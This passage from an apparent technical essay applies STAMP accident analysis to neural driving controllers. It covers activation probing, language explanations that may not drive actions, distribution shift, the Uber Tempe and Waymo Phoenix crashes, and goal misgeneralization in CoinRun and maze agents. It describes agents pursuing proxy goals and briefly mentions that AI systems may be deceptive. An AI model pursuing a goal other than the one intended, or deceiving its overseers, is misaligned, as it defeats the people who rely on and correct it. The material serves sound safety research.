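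Because of this flaw, the network trained on shortest paths handled detours badly. Without detours, 99 percent of its routes were valid. That fell to 69 percent when a random detour replaced its choice at 1 percent of the turns, and to 8 percent when detours replaced its choice at 10 percent of them. The network trained on random walks, which had seen far more unusual routes, still produced valid routes nearly every time with detours at 10 percent of the turns.

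Another of their examples shows that a program can make legal predictions at a high rate without any information about the board. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks deep. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks one at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

An investigator can apply the coherence test to a driving network with memory. Two recordings that reach the same scene by different routes should lead to the same command, unless something in the earlier images still matters, such as a pedestrian who has gone behind a van. If the commands differ without such a reason, the network does not have a single value for that situation, even if a probe reads the correct value in both cases.

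### Altering the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find information inside a network and tested whether the network used it. The network is recurrent and was trained by trial and reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. It is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its moves.

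Bush and colleagues looked for two variables in each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each could also have the value "never". The probe for a square used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. It predicted both variables far better than the same kind of probe given the raw board. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait a few steps before moving.

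To test whether the agent acted on these routes, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push the last box by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short one. They then added a probe's weights for a value to the activations at a square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

For squares on the short path they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long path the weights for the direction that led along it. As a control, they did the same with random weights of similar size. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long path:

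| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The probes' weights clearly worked better than random weights, so the agent's moves depend on something close to the variables that Bush and colleagues named. But random weights also succeeded in up to a third of the levels. Without that control, the 56 percent success rate for box routes in layer 1 might have looked like far stronger evidence than it is. The levels were also specially designed, and Bush and colleagues repeated some of the changes at every step, so the results are better evidence that these activations can steer the agent than of how it chose its path in an ordinary game.

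Jeon and colleagues adapted the method to driving. They altered the activations for one nearby vehicle so that the network would represent it in a different place, then checked whether the car's plan changed. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the policy trained to imitate drivers, 37 of 58 for the one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for a network that predicts the paths of several vehicles. But the researchers read the plan with another probe, not from the steering or braking, so the result shows that one set of activations affects another. An investigator would still have to check that the steering or braking command changes.

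Random controls are even more important after an accident, because the network's original command led to a collision and many arbitrary changes to it would have led to something better. Suppose the probe reads "person in path: no" for the moments before the crash, and adding the probe's weights for "yes" to the activations makes the network brake. If random changes of the same size make it brake about as often, the investigator has learned only that the command was easy to disturb, not that the missing value explains it. The change must also be modest, because activations far outside their usual range can produce outputs that no real scene would.

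### What end-to-end driving networks record

Many driving networks produce an intermediate output between the image and the command, and an investigator should find out whether the command depends on it. Some propose a set of paths and score each one. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, worked with one called Drive-JEPA, which proposes 32 paths and drives the one with the highest score, so the scores determine the action. If a vehicle logs the paths and scores, an investigator can see whether the network proposed a path that would have avoided the collision and how close its score came to the highest, but not why it scored lower.

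Other networks write text before they return a trajectory, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". This text may not reflect the process model, because in some designs it can't be the reason for the action. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive from their study because its trajectory planner doesn't take the text as input. ORION's planner works from an internal summary of the language model's activations instead of the words. Analysts can use a design document to check whether the planner takes the text as input before they run any tests.

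Manalu and colleagues then tested whether the text matters in networks where it could. They edited the text, kept the images the same and measured how far the trajectory moved. From this they subtracted the movement caused by a mere paraphrase, and expressed the result as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. Separately, they counted how often the car's unedited trajectory ended on the side, left or right, that the text had named. These are their results for three networks on the same set of driving events:

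| Network | Trajectory ended on the side named | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 26% | 1–10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 7% | 2–15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | under 1% | 14–19% |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its trajectory, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on where the car went. The images probably determined both. Changing the meaning had more effect in Alpamayo-1.5, yet the direction given in the text matched the car's direction no more often than chance. The count may understate the match for the Alpamayo networks, because their text often describes a small nudge within a lane, and on a bend the car may end up on the other side anyway. Even so, text can match an action without having influenced it, or influence an action without matching it.

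The networks' text responded to the scene. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object the text had cited, the new text never described it as present. But the trajectory did not always carry out the maneuver the new text described.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a network's text can agree with its action even if the action didn't depend on the text, because the network may have computed the action by another route and produced a fitting explanation alongside it. They compared versions of an Alpamayo network before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, using 200 scenes. The later version's trajectories often improved even where its text had not changed or had become worse.

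Text from a language model can affect what a system does if ordinary code acts on it. Jain and colleagues had a language model list facts about each scene, such as the distance to the next required stop, and wrote rules that discarded any of Drive-JEPA's paths that conflicted with the list, so every change to the car's path had a logged reason. The reason was often wrong. On a set of difficult scenes, the rules changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the reason in 40 percent of them. An investigator could compare such a list with the true state, as with the touchdown variable on the Mars Polar Lander.

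They also fed the same facts to a learned component that ranks paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of the frames, so it responded to them, but having them did not measurably improve its driving score.

For an accident investigation, the vehicle should therefore save its images, speed, any stored memory, the scores of rejected paths, the text and the exact software version. It should also save the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. Some networks, including the Alpamayo models, build a trajectory from random numbers, so a replay without the original seed may differ from the drive even if everything else is the same.

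### A scale from "correlates with" to "was used"

An investigator can match the wording of a finding to the evidence behind it:

| Wording | Evidence needed | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The command *correlates with* the variable | The two vary together over many drives | Treating text that matches the trajectory as the reason for it |
| The command *depends on* this part of the input | The command changes when the investigator changes only that part | Concluding from one pale coat that the network detects people |
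| The variable *is decodable* from the activations | A probe on new scenes does better than one trained on the raw input | Reporting "no value" because the log lacks one |
| The variable *affects* the command | Altering it in the activations changes the command more often than random changes do | Assuming that the network uses whatever a probe can read |
| The value *was used* in the accident | With the accident's own recording, correcting the value changes the command in time, and random changes rarely do | Explaining one crash by the network's behavior in other scenes |

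The drone results support "success depends on wind", because Senczyszyn and colleagues set the wind themselves, but they don't support any claim about a wind variable in the policy. The Sokoban results support "affects". The taxi results support only "is decodable" for the current intersection.

The test in the last row can also show that the probed part of the process model was correct. Suppose the probe reads "person in path: yes" throughout the final three seconds, and changing that value to "no" makes the car speed up. In that case, the network had the right value and its command depended on it, but it still didn't brake. The investigator should look for the fault in how the network turned that value into a command, or in another variable, such as the distance to the pedestrian.

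## Deciding whether a misclassification or a distribution shift is a process-model flaw

Once investigators have reconstructed what a network reported or responded to, they have to decide what kind of fault they found. Saying that the network misclassified an object or met a distribution shift doesn't identify the fault, because either description could fit a sensor problem, a process-model flaw, an unsafe braking rule or a gap in the specification, and each of these needs a different repair.

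### Five questions

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller issues an unsafe control action: its hardware fails, another controller sends it an unsafe command, its control algorithm is inadequate, or its process model is inadequate. Maintenance records and message logs will usually settle the first two. For the others, investigators can ask these questions in order:

1. Did the controller receive the information it needed, correct and in time? If not, feedback was missing or wrong.
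2. Did it hold the right values for the current state? If not, and the feedback was adequate, the state estimate was wrong.
3. Did its assumptions about the process hold in these conditions? If not, the learned assumptions were wrong.
4. Given the right values and assumptions, would its rule have chosen a safe action? If not, the control algorithm was wrong.
5. Did any requirement cover the situation? If not, a requirement was missing.

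The five questions follow information from the sensors to the control action, then move up to the people who specified the controller. Investigators should ask all five even after a "no", because an accident can involve several faults. A fault found under the first four counts only if correcting it, alone or together with others, would have changed the control action in time.

| Finding | Matching causes in Leveson and Thomas | Supporting evidence |
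|---|---|---|
| Feedback missing or wrong | Feedback is incorrect, late, absent or not part of the design | The recorded inputs don't allow anyone to work out the true value |
| State estimate wrong | The controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback | The inputs were sufficient, but the value held was wrong |
| Learned assumptions wrong | The process model misrepresents how the process behaves | Errors cluster in a condition that the investigator can name |
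| Control algorithm wrong | The algorithm is flawed, badly implemented or out of date | The action stays unsafe when the investigator supplies correct values |
| Requirement missing | No entry of its own | No specification, test or training scenario covers the situation |

The first two findings are hard to tell apart, and Leveson and Thomas are not consistent about the distinction. In one scenario, an airliner's automatic brakes stay off after landing because the wheel speed briefly reads zero while the anti-skid system is working. They classify this as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets. A page later, they list a zero reading from locked wheels on a moving aircraft as inadequate feedback. A workable test is whether the controller's inputs together were enough to work out the true value. An aircraft can't go from landing speed to a standstill in a fraction of a second, so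 a brake unit that also had the previous readings had enough information, and the fault would be in its state estimate.

Investigators can mix the camera's recorded images with images of empty roads and show them to people who don't know about the accident. If the viewers can't find the pedestrian either, the feedback was inadequate.

The third finding rests on a footnote by Leveson and Thomas about PID controllers. A PID controller computes its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a constant. Leveson and Thomas count these constants as part of the process model because the constants reflect how the process responds. A network's weights are also constants that fit a controller to a process, so there is a precedent for counting what they encode as part of the process model.

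Unlike a rule, an assumption can be true or false. "Vehicles travel in the direction they point" is an assumption, and "never brake harder than 7 m/s²" is a rule, which can be unsafe but not false. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples of a flawed control algorithm is a brake unit that sends no command because it assumes its previous one worked. By this test, the example belongs under the process model.

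A wrong learned assumption often produces a wrong state estimate, and the investigator should then record both. If a detector misses one well-lit pedestrian in a thousand, the investigator may need to record only a wrong state estimate. A wrong learned assumption is probably the cause if the detector misses half of the people in dark coats at dusk. Investigators can find this pattern only by testing the detector on many scenes.

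Leveson and Thomas derive requirements by inverting unsafe control actions, so if the analysts overlook an unsafe action, the corresponding requirement will be missing. With a neural network, the investigator must also check the training data. The National Academies point out that these data in effect specify what a learned component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete. A written requirement with no matching training examples has no effect on the weights.

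### When a misclassification counts

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes treating all perception as a measurement of state, with accuracy meaning closeness to the true state. An object's class is then a measured value, like its distance. But accident analysis needs a narrower standard than accuracy, because many wrong values don't change what a controller does.

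Under the earlier definition of a flawed state estimate, a misclassification counts only if the controller used the predicted class and the true class would have changed the action in time. For example, a wrong class that appears only on a display doesn't count.

The Tempe crash shows why a finding of "misclassification" would be too coarse. Applying the five questions to the crash gives the following answers:

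| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was the feedback adequate? | Yes. Radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian from more than 100 meters away. |
| Was the state estimate right? | No. The class was wrong, and the software discarded her earlier positions whenever the class changed. |
| Did the assumptions hold? | The assumption that vehicles follow their lane holds for vehicles. It affected her only because the software had classed her as one. |
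| Was the control algorithm safe? | No. The software suppressed braking for a second after it had correctly predicted that she would be in the SUV's path. |
| Did a requirement cover the situation? | No. The design made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. |

The class was therefore part of a process-model flaw, although the harm came from changes in the class rather than from any single wrong label. If the software had classified the pedestrian as a bicycle throughout, it would at least have kept the record of her path across the road.

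Uber could have known that people crossed at this spot. The NTSB describes a brick path that looked like a walkway on the median beside the crash site, and signs telling pedestrians not to cross there. Uber's maps of its test routes recorded signs.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gives a different account, in which the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. If so, the process model could not hold the value "pedestrian" at that spot. The misclassification would then come from a missing requirement, and more training images of people pushing bicycles would not have helped. This account is doubtful because, according to the NTSB, the software assigned the class first and the goal afterward.

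Even a correct finding of misclassification shows only that the value held differed from the true one, not why. The National Academies list several possible sources of such errors: training data that don't cover the operating domain, a tendency to do worse on uncommon cases, reliance on accidental correlations, and wrong labels in the training data. Any of them could produce the same log entry. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the problem with a scenario in which the brake unit registers the aircraft as airborne because it received no touchdown signal. They stop there, ask why the signal was missing, and note that the scenario needs to be finished. An analysis that ends at "the network classed the pedestrian as a vehicle" is also unfinished, because it doesn't explain the error.

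### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is usually defined for a classifier. Let *x* be an input, such as an image, and *y* the correct answer, such as "person". Then *p*(*x*) is how often each input occurs, *p*(*y*) is how often each answer is correct, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is how likely each answer is to be correct, given the input.

- In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y*|*x*) doesn't. A detector trained by day goes into use at dusk. The images look different, but a person is still a person.
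- In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes, but each class looks the same as before, so *p*(*x*|*y*) stays constant. A detector trained in a city goes into use on a freeway, where people are rare.
- In concept shift, *p*(*y*|*x*) changes, so the same input needs a different answer. A city that used to allow brief stops at red curbs now forbids them, and "stopping allowed" becomes the wrong label for an unchanged image.

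In a control loop, the process can also start to respond differently to the same command, as the simulated drone did in the wind. This changes the probability of the next state given the current state and action, a shift that none of the three definitions describes.

The National Academies classify shifts by origin instead. The training data may leave out part of the operating domain, the data may come from a simulator, or rare cases may become common. Their example of rare cases becoming common is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

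A single accident can't establish a distribution shift, because one image isn't a distribution. The investigator needs to know how often the accident's conditions occurred in training and in use, and how the error rate differed between the two. For example, if pedestrians in dark coats were as common in the training data as on the street, the detector was bad at recognizing them but there was no shift.

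### A worked example of label shift

Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 95 percent of images that contain a person and in 1 percent of those that don't. Its manufacturer tested it in a city, where 5 percent of images contain a person, and then installed it in cars that drive on freeways, where 0.1 percent do. For 100,000 images from each place:

| | City | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a person | 5,000 | 100 |
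| Correct alarms | 4,750 | 95 |
| Missed people | 250 | 5 |
| False alarms | 950 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 83% | 9% |
| Share of all images handled correctly | 98.8% | 99.0% |

If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the share of images with a person, the share of alarms that are correct is

*P*(person | alarm) = *h*π / (*h*π + *f*(1 − π))

The detector recognizes people exactly as well on the freeway as in the city, and its overall accuracy has risen slightly, but 10 out of 11 alarms are now false. A planner that brakes hard at every alarm will brake unnecessarily 999 times, and a truck may be close behind on one of those occasions.

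Although the shift explains the false alarms, the finding depends on which part of the system relied on the 5 percent. If engineers wrote the planner to trust every alarm because 83 percent were correct in the city, the wrong assumption is in the planner's design. If the detector returns a score, the assumption may be in its weights, because training on city images teaches a network how common people are there. A score that was calibrated in the city then overstates the probability of a person on the freeway. An engineer can correct it without retraining by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new odds of a person to the old:

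new odds = old odds × [0.001 / 0.999] / [0.05 / 0.95] ≈ old odds × 0.019

The correction turns a city score of 0.83, or odds of 5 to 1, into odds of about 0.095 to 1, which is the 9 percent in the table. It works only if the hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both places.

The opposite move, from freeways to city streets, is more dangerous to pedestrians. Even if the detector's hit rate stays at 95 percent, it will miss 250 people per 100,000 images instead of 5. It may well do worse, because freeway images contain so few people that mistakes on them have little effect on training. A requirement that specified only overall accuracy would not have ruled out this detector, so the fifth question matters here as well.

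### Three readings of the same shift

If a distribution shift contributed to an accident, an analyst could record a flaw in the network's process model, a change in the controlled process that the process model did not reflect, or a flaw in the designers' model of the operating domain.

On the first reading, the weights hold regularities about the process that no longer apply, much as badly tuned constants in a PID controller misrepresent how the process responds. This reading explains the unsafe action itself, because the network computed its output from those weights. Investigators can test it by checking whether errors are more frequent wherever the regularities fail. But a distribution shift alone doesn't justify this reading, because a network can still produce the right output on unfamiliar inputs.

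On the second reading, the controller was adequate until its environment changed. Leveson and Thomas allow for this, writing that a control algorithm can become inadequate over time. An engineer could not have trained a detector on a vehicle type that did not exist yet. The National Academies say that systems in open environments need an outer loop in which people collect data on new kinds of objects, retrain the network and adjust the controls. After an accident, the flaw may be that these people did not get the feedback they needed about the change. This argument fails for conditions that existed before release, such as dusk.

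On the third reading, the flaw is in the process models of the people who chose the training data and decided where the system could operate. A network with frozen weights can't revise its assumptions, so only they could have dealt with the mismatch. In Tempe, Uber limited its tests to speeds of up to 45 miles per hour and excluded heavy rain and snow, but set no limits on lighting. This reading fits STAMP because designers and users are controllers too. Rismani and colleagues record a user's wrong idea of what an AI system can do as a mismatch between the controller's process model and the process. But this reading can't explain why the network produced the output it did on the day of the accident, since two networks trained on the same data may respond differently to the same unfamiliar scene.

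These readings are compatible because they describe different control loops. The evidence decides which of them apply:

| Condition at the accident | What to record |
|---|---|
| Inside the operating domain, well covered in training | A wrong state estimate. There was no shift to explain it. |
| Inside the operating domain, poorly covered in training | A wrong learned assumption, and a flaw in the designers' model of their data |
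| Outside the operating domain | A wrong learned assumption, if the output was wrong, and the reason the system was operating there |
| Covered at release, but the world changed afterward | A wrong learned assumption, and missing feedback from use to the developers |

The case in the third row is often a perception problem too. The National Academies note that a system for detecting whether a vehicle is inside its operating domain may itself use machine learning, for example to recognize fog, and will then make its own errors.

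Barrett and colleagues describe a case in which the AI changes. An agent that flags possible bomb threats learns from experience that other patterns predict them better than the terms its human controller selected, and starts using those patterns. The controller intervenes to correct this and unintentionally makes a loss more likely. Barrett and colleagues record an "incomplete process model", meaning the human's, though the agent's model may have improved. An investigator who wrote only "process-model flaw" would leave it unclear whose model was at fault.

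### A towed pickup truck in Phoenix

On December 11, 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck that was pulling a pickup backward. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. The car's front left hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, the relative speeds were low and nobody was hurt.

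Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes the defect as a possible wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. The error could occur if the towed vehicle's rearmost axle was turned so far that the vehicle stayed at an angle instead of tracking behind the tow truck. The recall covered 444 driving systems, and Waymo had updated the software in all of them by January 12, 2024. Waymo's public statement, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the towed vehicle.

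The five questions identify the flaw as a wrong assumption about how an object moves. Waymo reported no sensor trouble and did not say that its cars had missed the pickup or misjudged its position. An ordinary vehicle moves roughly in the direction it points, and an ordinary trailer follows whatever pulls it. The pickup did neither, so a car could have had the pickup's position and angle right at every moment and still have predicted the wrong path.

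Two cars with the affected software hit the same oddly positioned pickup truck within minutes, which suggests a systematic error in the software rather than a chance misreading. Two collisions with one truck is a small sample, though. The mismatch also persisted, so each car may have had time to compare its predictions with the pickup's actual movement. If it did, an update rule that detected repeated wrong predictions could have corrected them, and the lack of such a rule would be a second fault.

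It is unknown whether the assumption was learned, because Waymo did not say whether a trained network or hand-written code predicted the motion. It entered "not reported" for the cause of the defect on the recall form. The STAMP finding is the same either way, because a process model includes the ways the process can change, but the repair would differ. An engineer could search hand-written code for the line that ties motion to orientation, but would first have to test a network on other objects that don't move the way they point, such as a car sliding sideways on ice.

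Distribution shift explains little here. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, but people were towing vehicles badly long before its cars existed. Waymo did not say whether its developers had ever tested prediction on a vehicle at an angle to its direction of travel, which would be more useful to know.

### The right state and the wrong action

A network can also hold the right value and still act unsafely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

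Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains capable in the new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They write that capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward. In STAMP's terms, a loss of capability would suggest a process-model flaw, and a wrong goal would suggest a flaw in the control algorithm.

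The evidence from CoinRun doesn't settle which of these is correct. Langosco and colleagues allow that the agent may not recognize the coin in a new place, which would be a wrong state estimate. They also tested the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. A visible coin made no significant difference to its estimates across 950 images, but the critic doesn't choose the agent's moves.

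The agent could also behave this way because it learned that the coin is always by the wall. To separate this explanation from a tendency to go right, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. That favors the "go right" explanation, but not conclusively. Touching the coin had ended every training level, so the agent had never had to learn to stop there.

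A related experiment gives stronger evidence that the state was right. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner anyway. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The network reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them, more often when the cheese was close to the fork between the two paths.

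In the middle of the network, they found 11 channels, or grids of activations, whose values tracked the cheese's position. Replacing these values with values from another maze changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the network represented the cheese's position and its moves depended partly on that position, but in many mazes it still went to the corner. For those mazes, the best entry in the analysis is a control algorithm that gives too much weight to the corner.

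An investigator would want to confirm this for each failure by reading the channels in the maze where it occurred. Mini and colleagues picked the 11 channels by eye, and moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing the channels did, so other parts of the network probably also represent the cheese's position.

Success rates can hide a wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, which looks like partial success. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, because a character running to the right often bumps into a coin on the way. Likewise, a car that has always stopped for pedestrians at crosswalks may have been responding to the crosswalks rather than the pedestrians.

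*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured how agents performed in levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute called for the same behavior, and how well they achieved the substitute goal in levels where the two called for different behavior. Agents that do well on both measures have kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. Investigators could apply the same check to the car by testing it with pedestrians at crosswalks, with pedestrians elsewhere and at empty crosswalks.

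More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere in a level. These improvements don't show whether the original fault was in the state estimate, an assumption or the rule, because more varied examples could repair any of the three.

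According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), formal work on goal misgeneralization has not defined what counts as low reward. An accident analyst can avoid this difficulty by using the hazard to determine whether an action was unsafe, without deciding how low the network's reward was or what its true goal was.

### What ISO 21448 adds

Under ISO 21448, the functional insufficiency in the Phoenix collisions would be poor prediction of a towed vehicle's motion, and the triggering condition would be a pickup towed backward at a persistent angle.

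STAMP has no separate entry for the trigger. The context of an unsafe control action describes what made the action dangerous, which is different from what triggered the error. In the invented dusk accident, the context is that a person was in the car's path. The detector missed the person because they wore a dark coat at dusk, which is the trigger. An analyst who records only the context may forget to ask which other scenes would produce the same error, and testers need to know this to reproduce it.

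The pairing doesn't identify where in the control loop the insufficiency lies, and it can make a designer's decision look like a property of the scene. At Tempe, the trigger would be a person crossing away from a crosswalk, an ordinary event that the design didn't provide for. The trigger is best recorded in an extra column beside the five findings.

### What Gansch and Adee add

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, use a control loop that resembles Leveson's, but their controller is the organization developing the vehicle. The controlled process is the vehicle in its environment, and feedback comes from studying that environment, testing prototypes and observing vehicles in use. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in the developers' models:

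- Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains within a chosen probabilistic model.
- Epistemic uncertainty is a known lack of knowledge, such as an error rate that the developers have only estimated roughly.
- Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance, within the model, of something relevant.

Their example is a camera system whose developers planned only for cars and pedestrians. Gansch and Adee assume that 60 percent of the objects it meets are cars, 30 percent are pedestrians and 10 percent are something else. They also assume that the system reports "none" for 4.5 percent of cars and pedestrians and for 70 percent of unknown objects. The share of unknown objects among the "none" reports is then

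0.1 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

Only one object in ten is of an unknown kind, but these objects account for most of the cases in which the system reports nothing. The probabilities given for unknown objects add up to only 0.9, but assigning the missing 0.1 to "none" would raise the result only to 66 percent.

An analyst using STAMP would record "the process model had no value for this object" in all these cases. Gansch and Adee also record what the developers lacked, which helps identify a remedy. More observation reduces epistemic uncertainty, but if an object is missing from the model, developers need to study the environment again and expand the model. Gansch and Adee expect redundant components to help little with ontological uncertainty, and they recommend observing vehicles in use.

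The scheme needs care when applied to real accidents because, as Gansch and Adee admit, the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. The Phoenix collisions reflect epistemic uncertainty if Waymo's developers had considered badly towed vehicles, and ontological uncertainty if they hadn't. Gansch and Adee also distinguish the models in people's heads from the models an organization writes down, which is useful for the Tempe crash. Calling that flaw ignorance would excuse Uber too easily, because its engineers presumably knew that people cross streets away from crosswalks, but the design did not reflect it.

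The aleatory category carries a similar risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) divides uncertainty into only two kinds, aleatory and epistemic, and gives a pedestrian's unpredictable appearance in the lane as an example of aleatory uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce. An investigator who accepted that label for the dusk accident might look no further. Gansch and Adee more carefully treat randomness as irreducible only relative to the model the developers chose. A model that included parked vans, bus stops and the time of day would make some pedestrians' appearances much more predictable, and its developers could have the car slow down in those places.

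## Describing the flaw without crediting the network with beliefs

After classifying a flaw, the analyst has to describe it in a report, but much of STAMP's own teaching material describes controllers as if they had minds. In *STPA Introduction* (2024), John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, labels the box inside the controller "Process model (beliefs)". He uses that label for managers, human operators and automated controllers alike, and adds that all controllers form beliefs. In his diagram of the Mars Polar Lander accident, the computer "incorrectly believes" that the spacecraft is on the ground. Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as "the AI's understanding" of how the controlled process works. Mathematicians may call a list of probabilities a belief state, but few readers of an accident report will take the word that way.

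### What the word "belief" adds

The word "belief" is useful because asking what a controller believed leads an analyst to look beyond broken parts to the value the controller acted on. Thomas objects that accident models built on chains of failures leave out reasoning and decision-making, including beliefs and past experience. Asking about beliefs also lets analysts use the same diagram for pilots and software. Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that engineers usually call a human's process model a mental model, but that the basic concept is the same.

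Analysts can get this benefit without speaking of beliefs. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) also lists the contents of a process model without mental words, in the same three parts that Leveson gives. The handbook's table for an airliner's brake control unit avoids mental words too, with entries such as "Aircraft landed" and "Aircraft is skidding".

"Believed" can also hide a question the analyst should have asked. In slides on the crash of a Learjet 60, Thomas describes tires that disintegrated during takeoff. The pilots tried to stop by commanding reverse thrust, but the computer increased thrust instead, and four people died. One line of the slide reads "Computer believed aircraft in flight". The notes to the slide explain more precisely that the tire explosion had damaged sensors that check whether the landing gear is on the ground, and that the software allowed reverse thrust only if all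 the sensors were working.

If the software withheld reverse thrust because it held the value "in flight", its process model was wrong, and engineers could add another source for that variable. But the software may have had no such value, only a rule that withheld reverse thrust whenever a sensor was out, in which case engineers would need to change the rule. An investigator could find out which from the code, but writing that the software "believed" the aircraft was in flight assumes that it held a wrong value.

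The word "understanding" causes a different problem. Barrett and colleagues write that an AI's understanding comes from its training and fine-tuning. That describes the learned assumptions, which don't change from moment to moment, so an analyst who followed the definition closely could fill in the process model without recording the value the network held at the time of the crash. Barrett and colleagues' glossary, which repeats the handbook's phrase "internal beliefs used to make decisions", would cover that value.

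Barrett and colleagues also write that the comparison with people is natural because humans and AI systems are both "grown", both rely on very large neural networks that are hard to inspect, and both may be deceptive. They add that the two may differ in speed, in optimization pressure and in how far deception can scale. These points are relevant to how hard an AI is to control, but whether "understanding" refers to the same thing in both cases is a separate question.

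### Did Uber's software believe that she was a bicycle?

In Tempe, Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards for when we can call such a state a belief.

The computer scientist John McCarthy was the most permissive about crediting machines with beliefs. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) holds that describing them this way is sometimes correct "if done conservatively" and sometimes necessary to express what we know about a machine's state. For McCarthy, a description is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He was willing to credit a thermostat with three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He didn't think this settled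 whether the thermostat has a mind, because he preferred to consider one mental quality at a time.

If a human driver had told investigators, "I thought it was a bicycle," they could infer that she expected it to move as bicycles do, remembered it crossing the turn lanes, and would have changed her mind on seeing someone walking beside it. The class "bicycle" in Uber's software supports very little of this. The class determined which typical courses the software considered, and the change of class made the software discard the object's earlier positions. By McCarthy's standard, "the software treated the object as a bicycle when predicting its path" is acceptable, but "believed" conveys much more about the driver than about the software.

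McCarthy also thought that mental descriptions are most useful for systems whose structure we know little about. The NTSB had a description of Uber's rules, so "the class was bicycle" was shorter and more exact than a statement about the car's beliefs. Mental descriptions are better suited to the hypothetical car with a single policy network, at least until somebody has examined its activations.

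Dennett's intentional stance is a general strategy of describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals if doing so predicts its behavior well. Such a description predicts the software's behavior in the Tempe crash badly. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software's predicted path put a bicycle in front of the SUV. A system that believed this and wanted to avoid a collision would have braked as hard as it could, but the software suppressed braking for a second.

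A defender of the stance could add another belief, that hard braking is dangerous when the alarm may be false. The description would then fit, but the concern about false alarms was Uber's, and its engineers had turned it into a rule. Words like "belief" and "concern" accurately describe the people who designed the controller but become misleading when the analyst applies them to the SUV.

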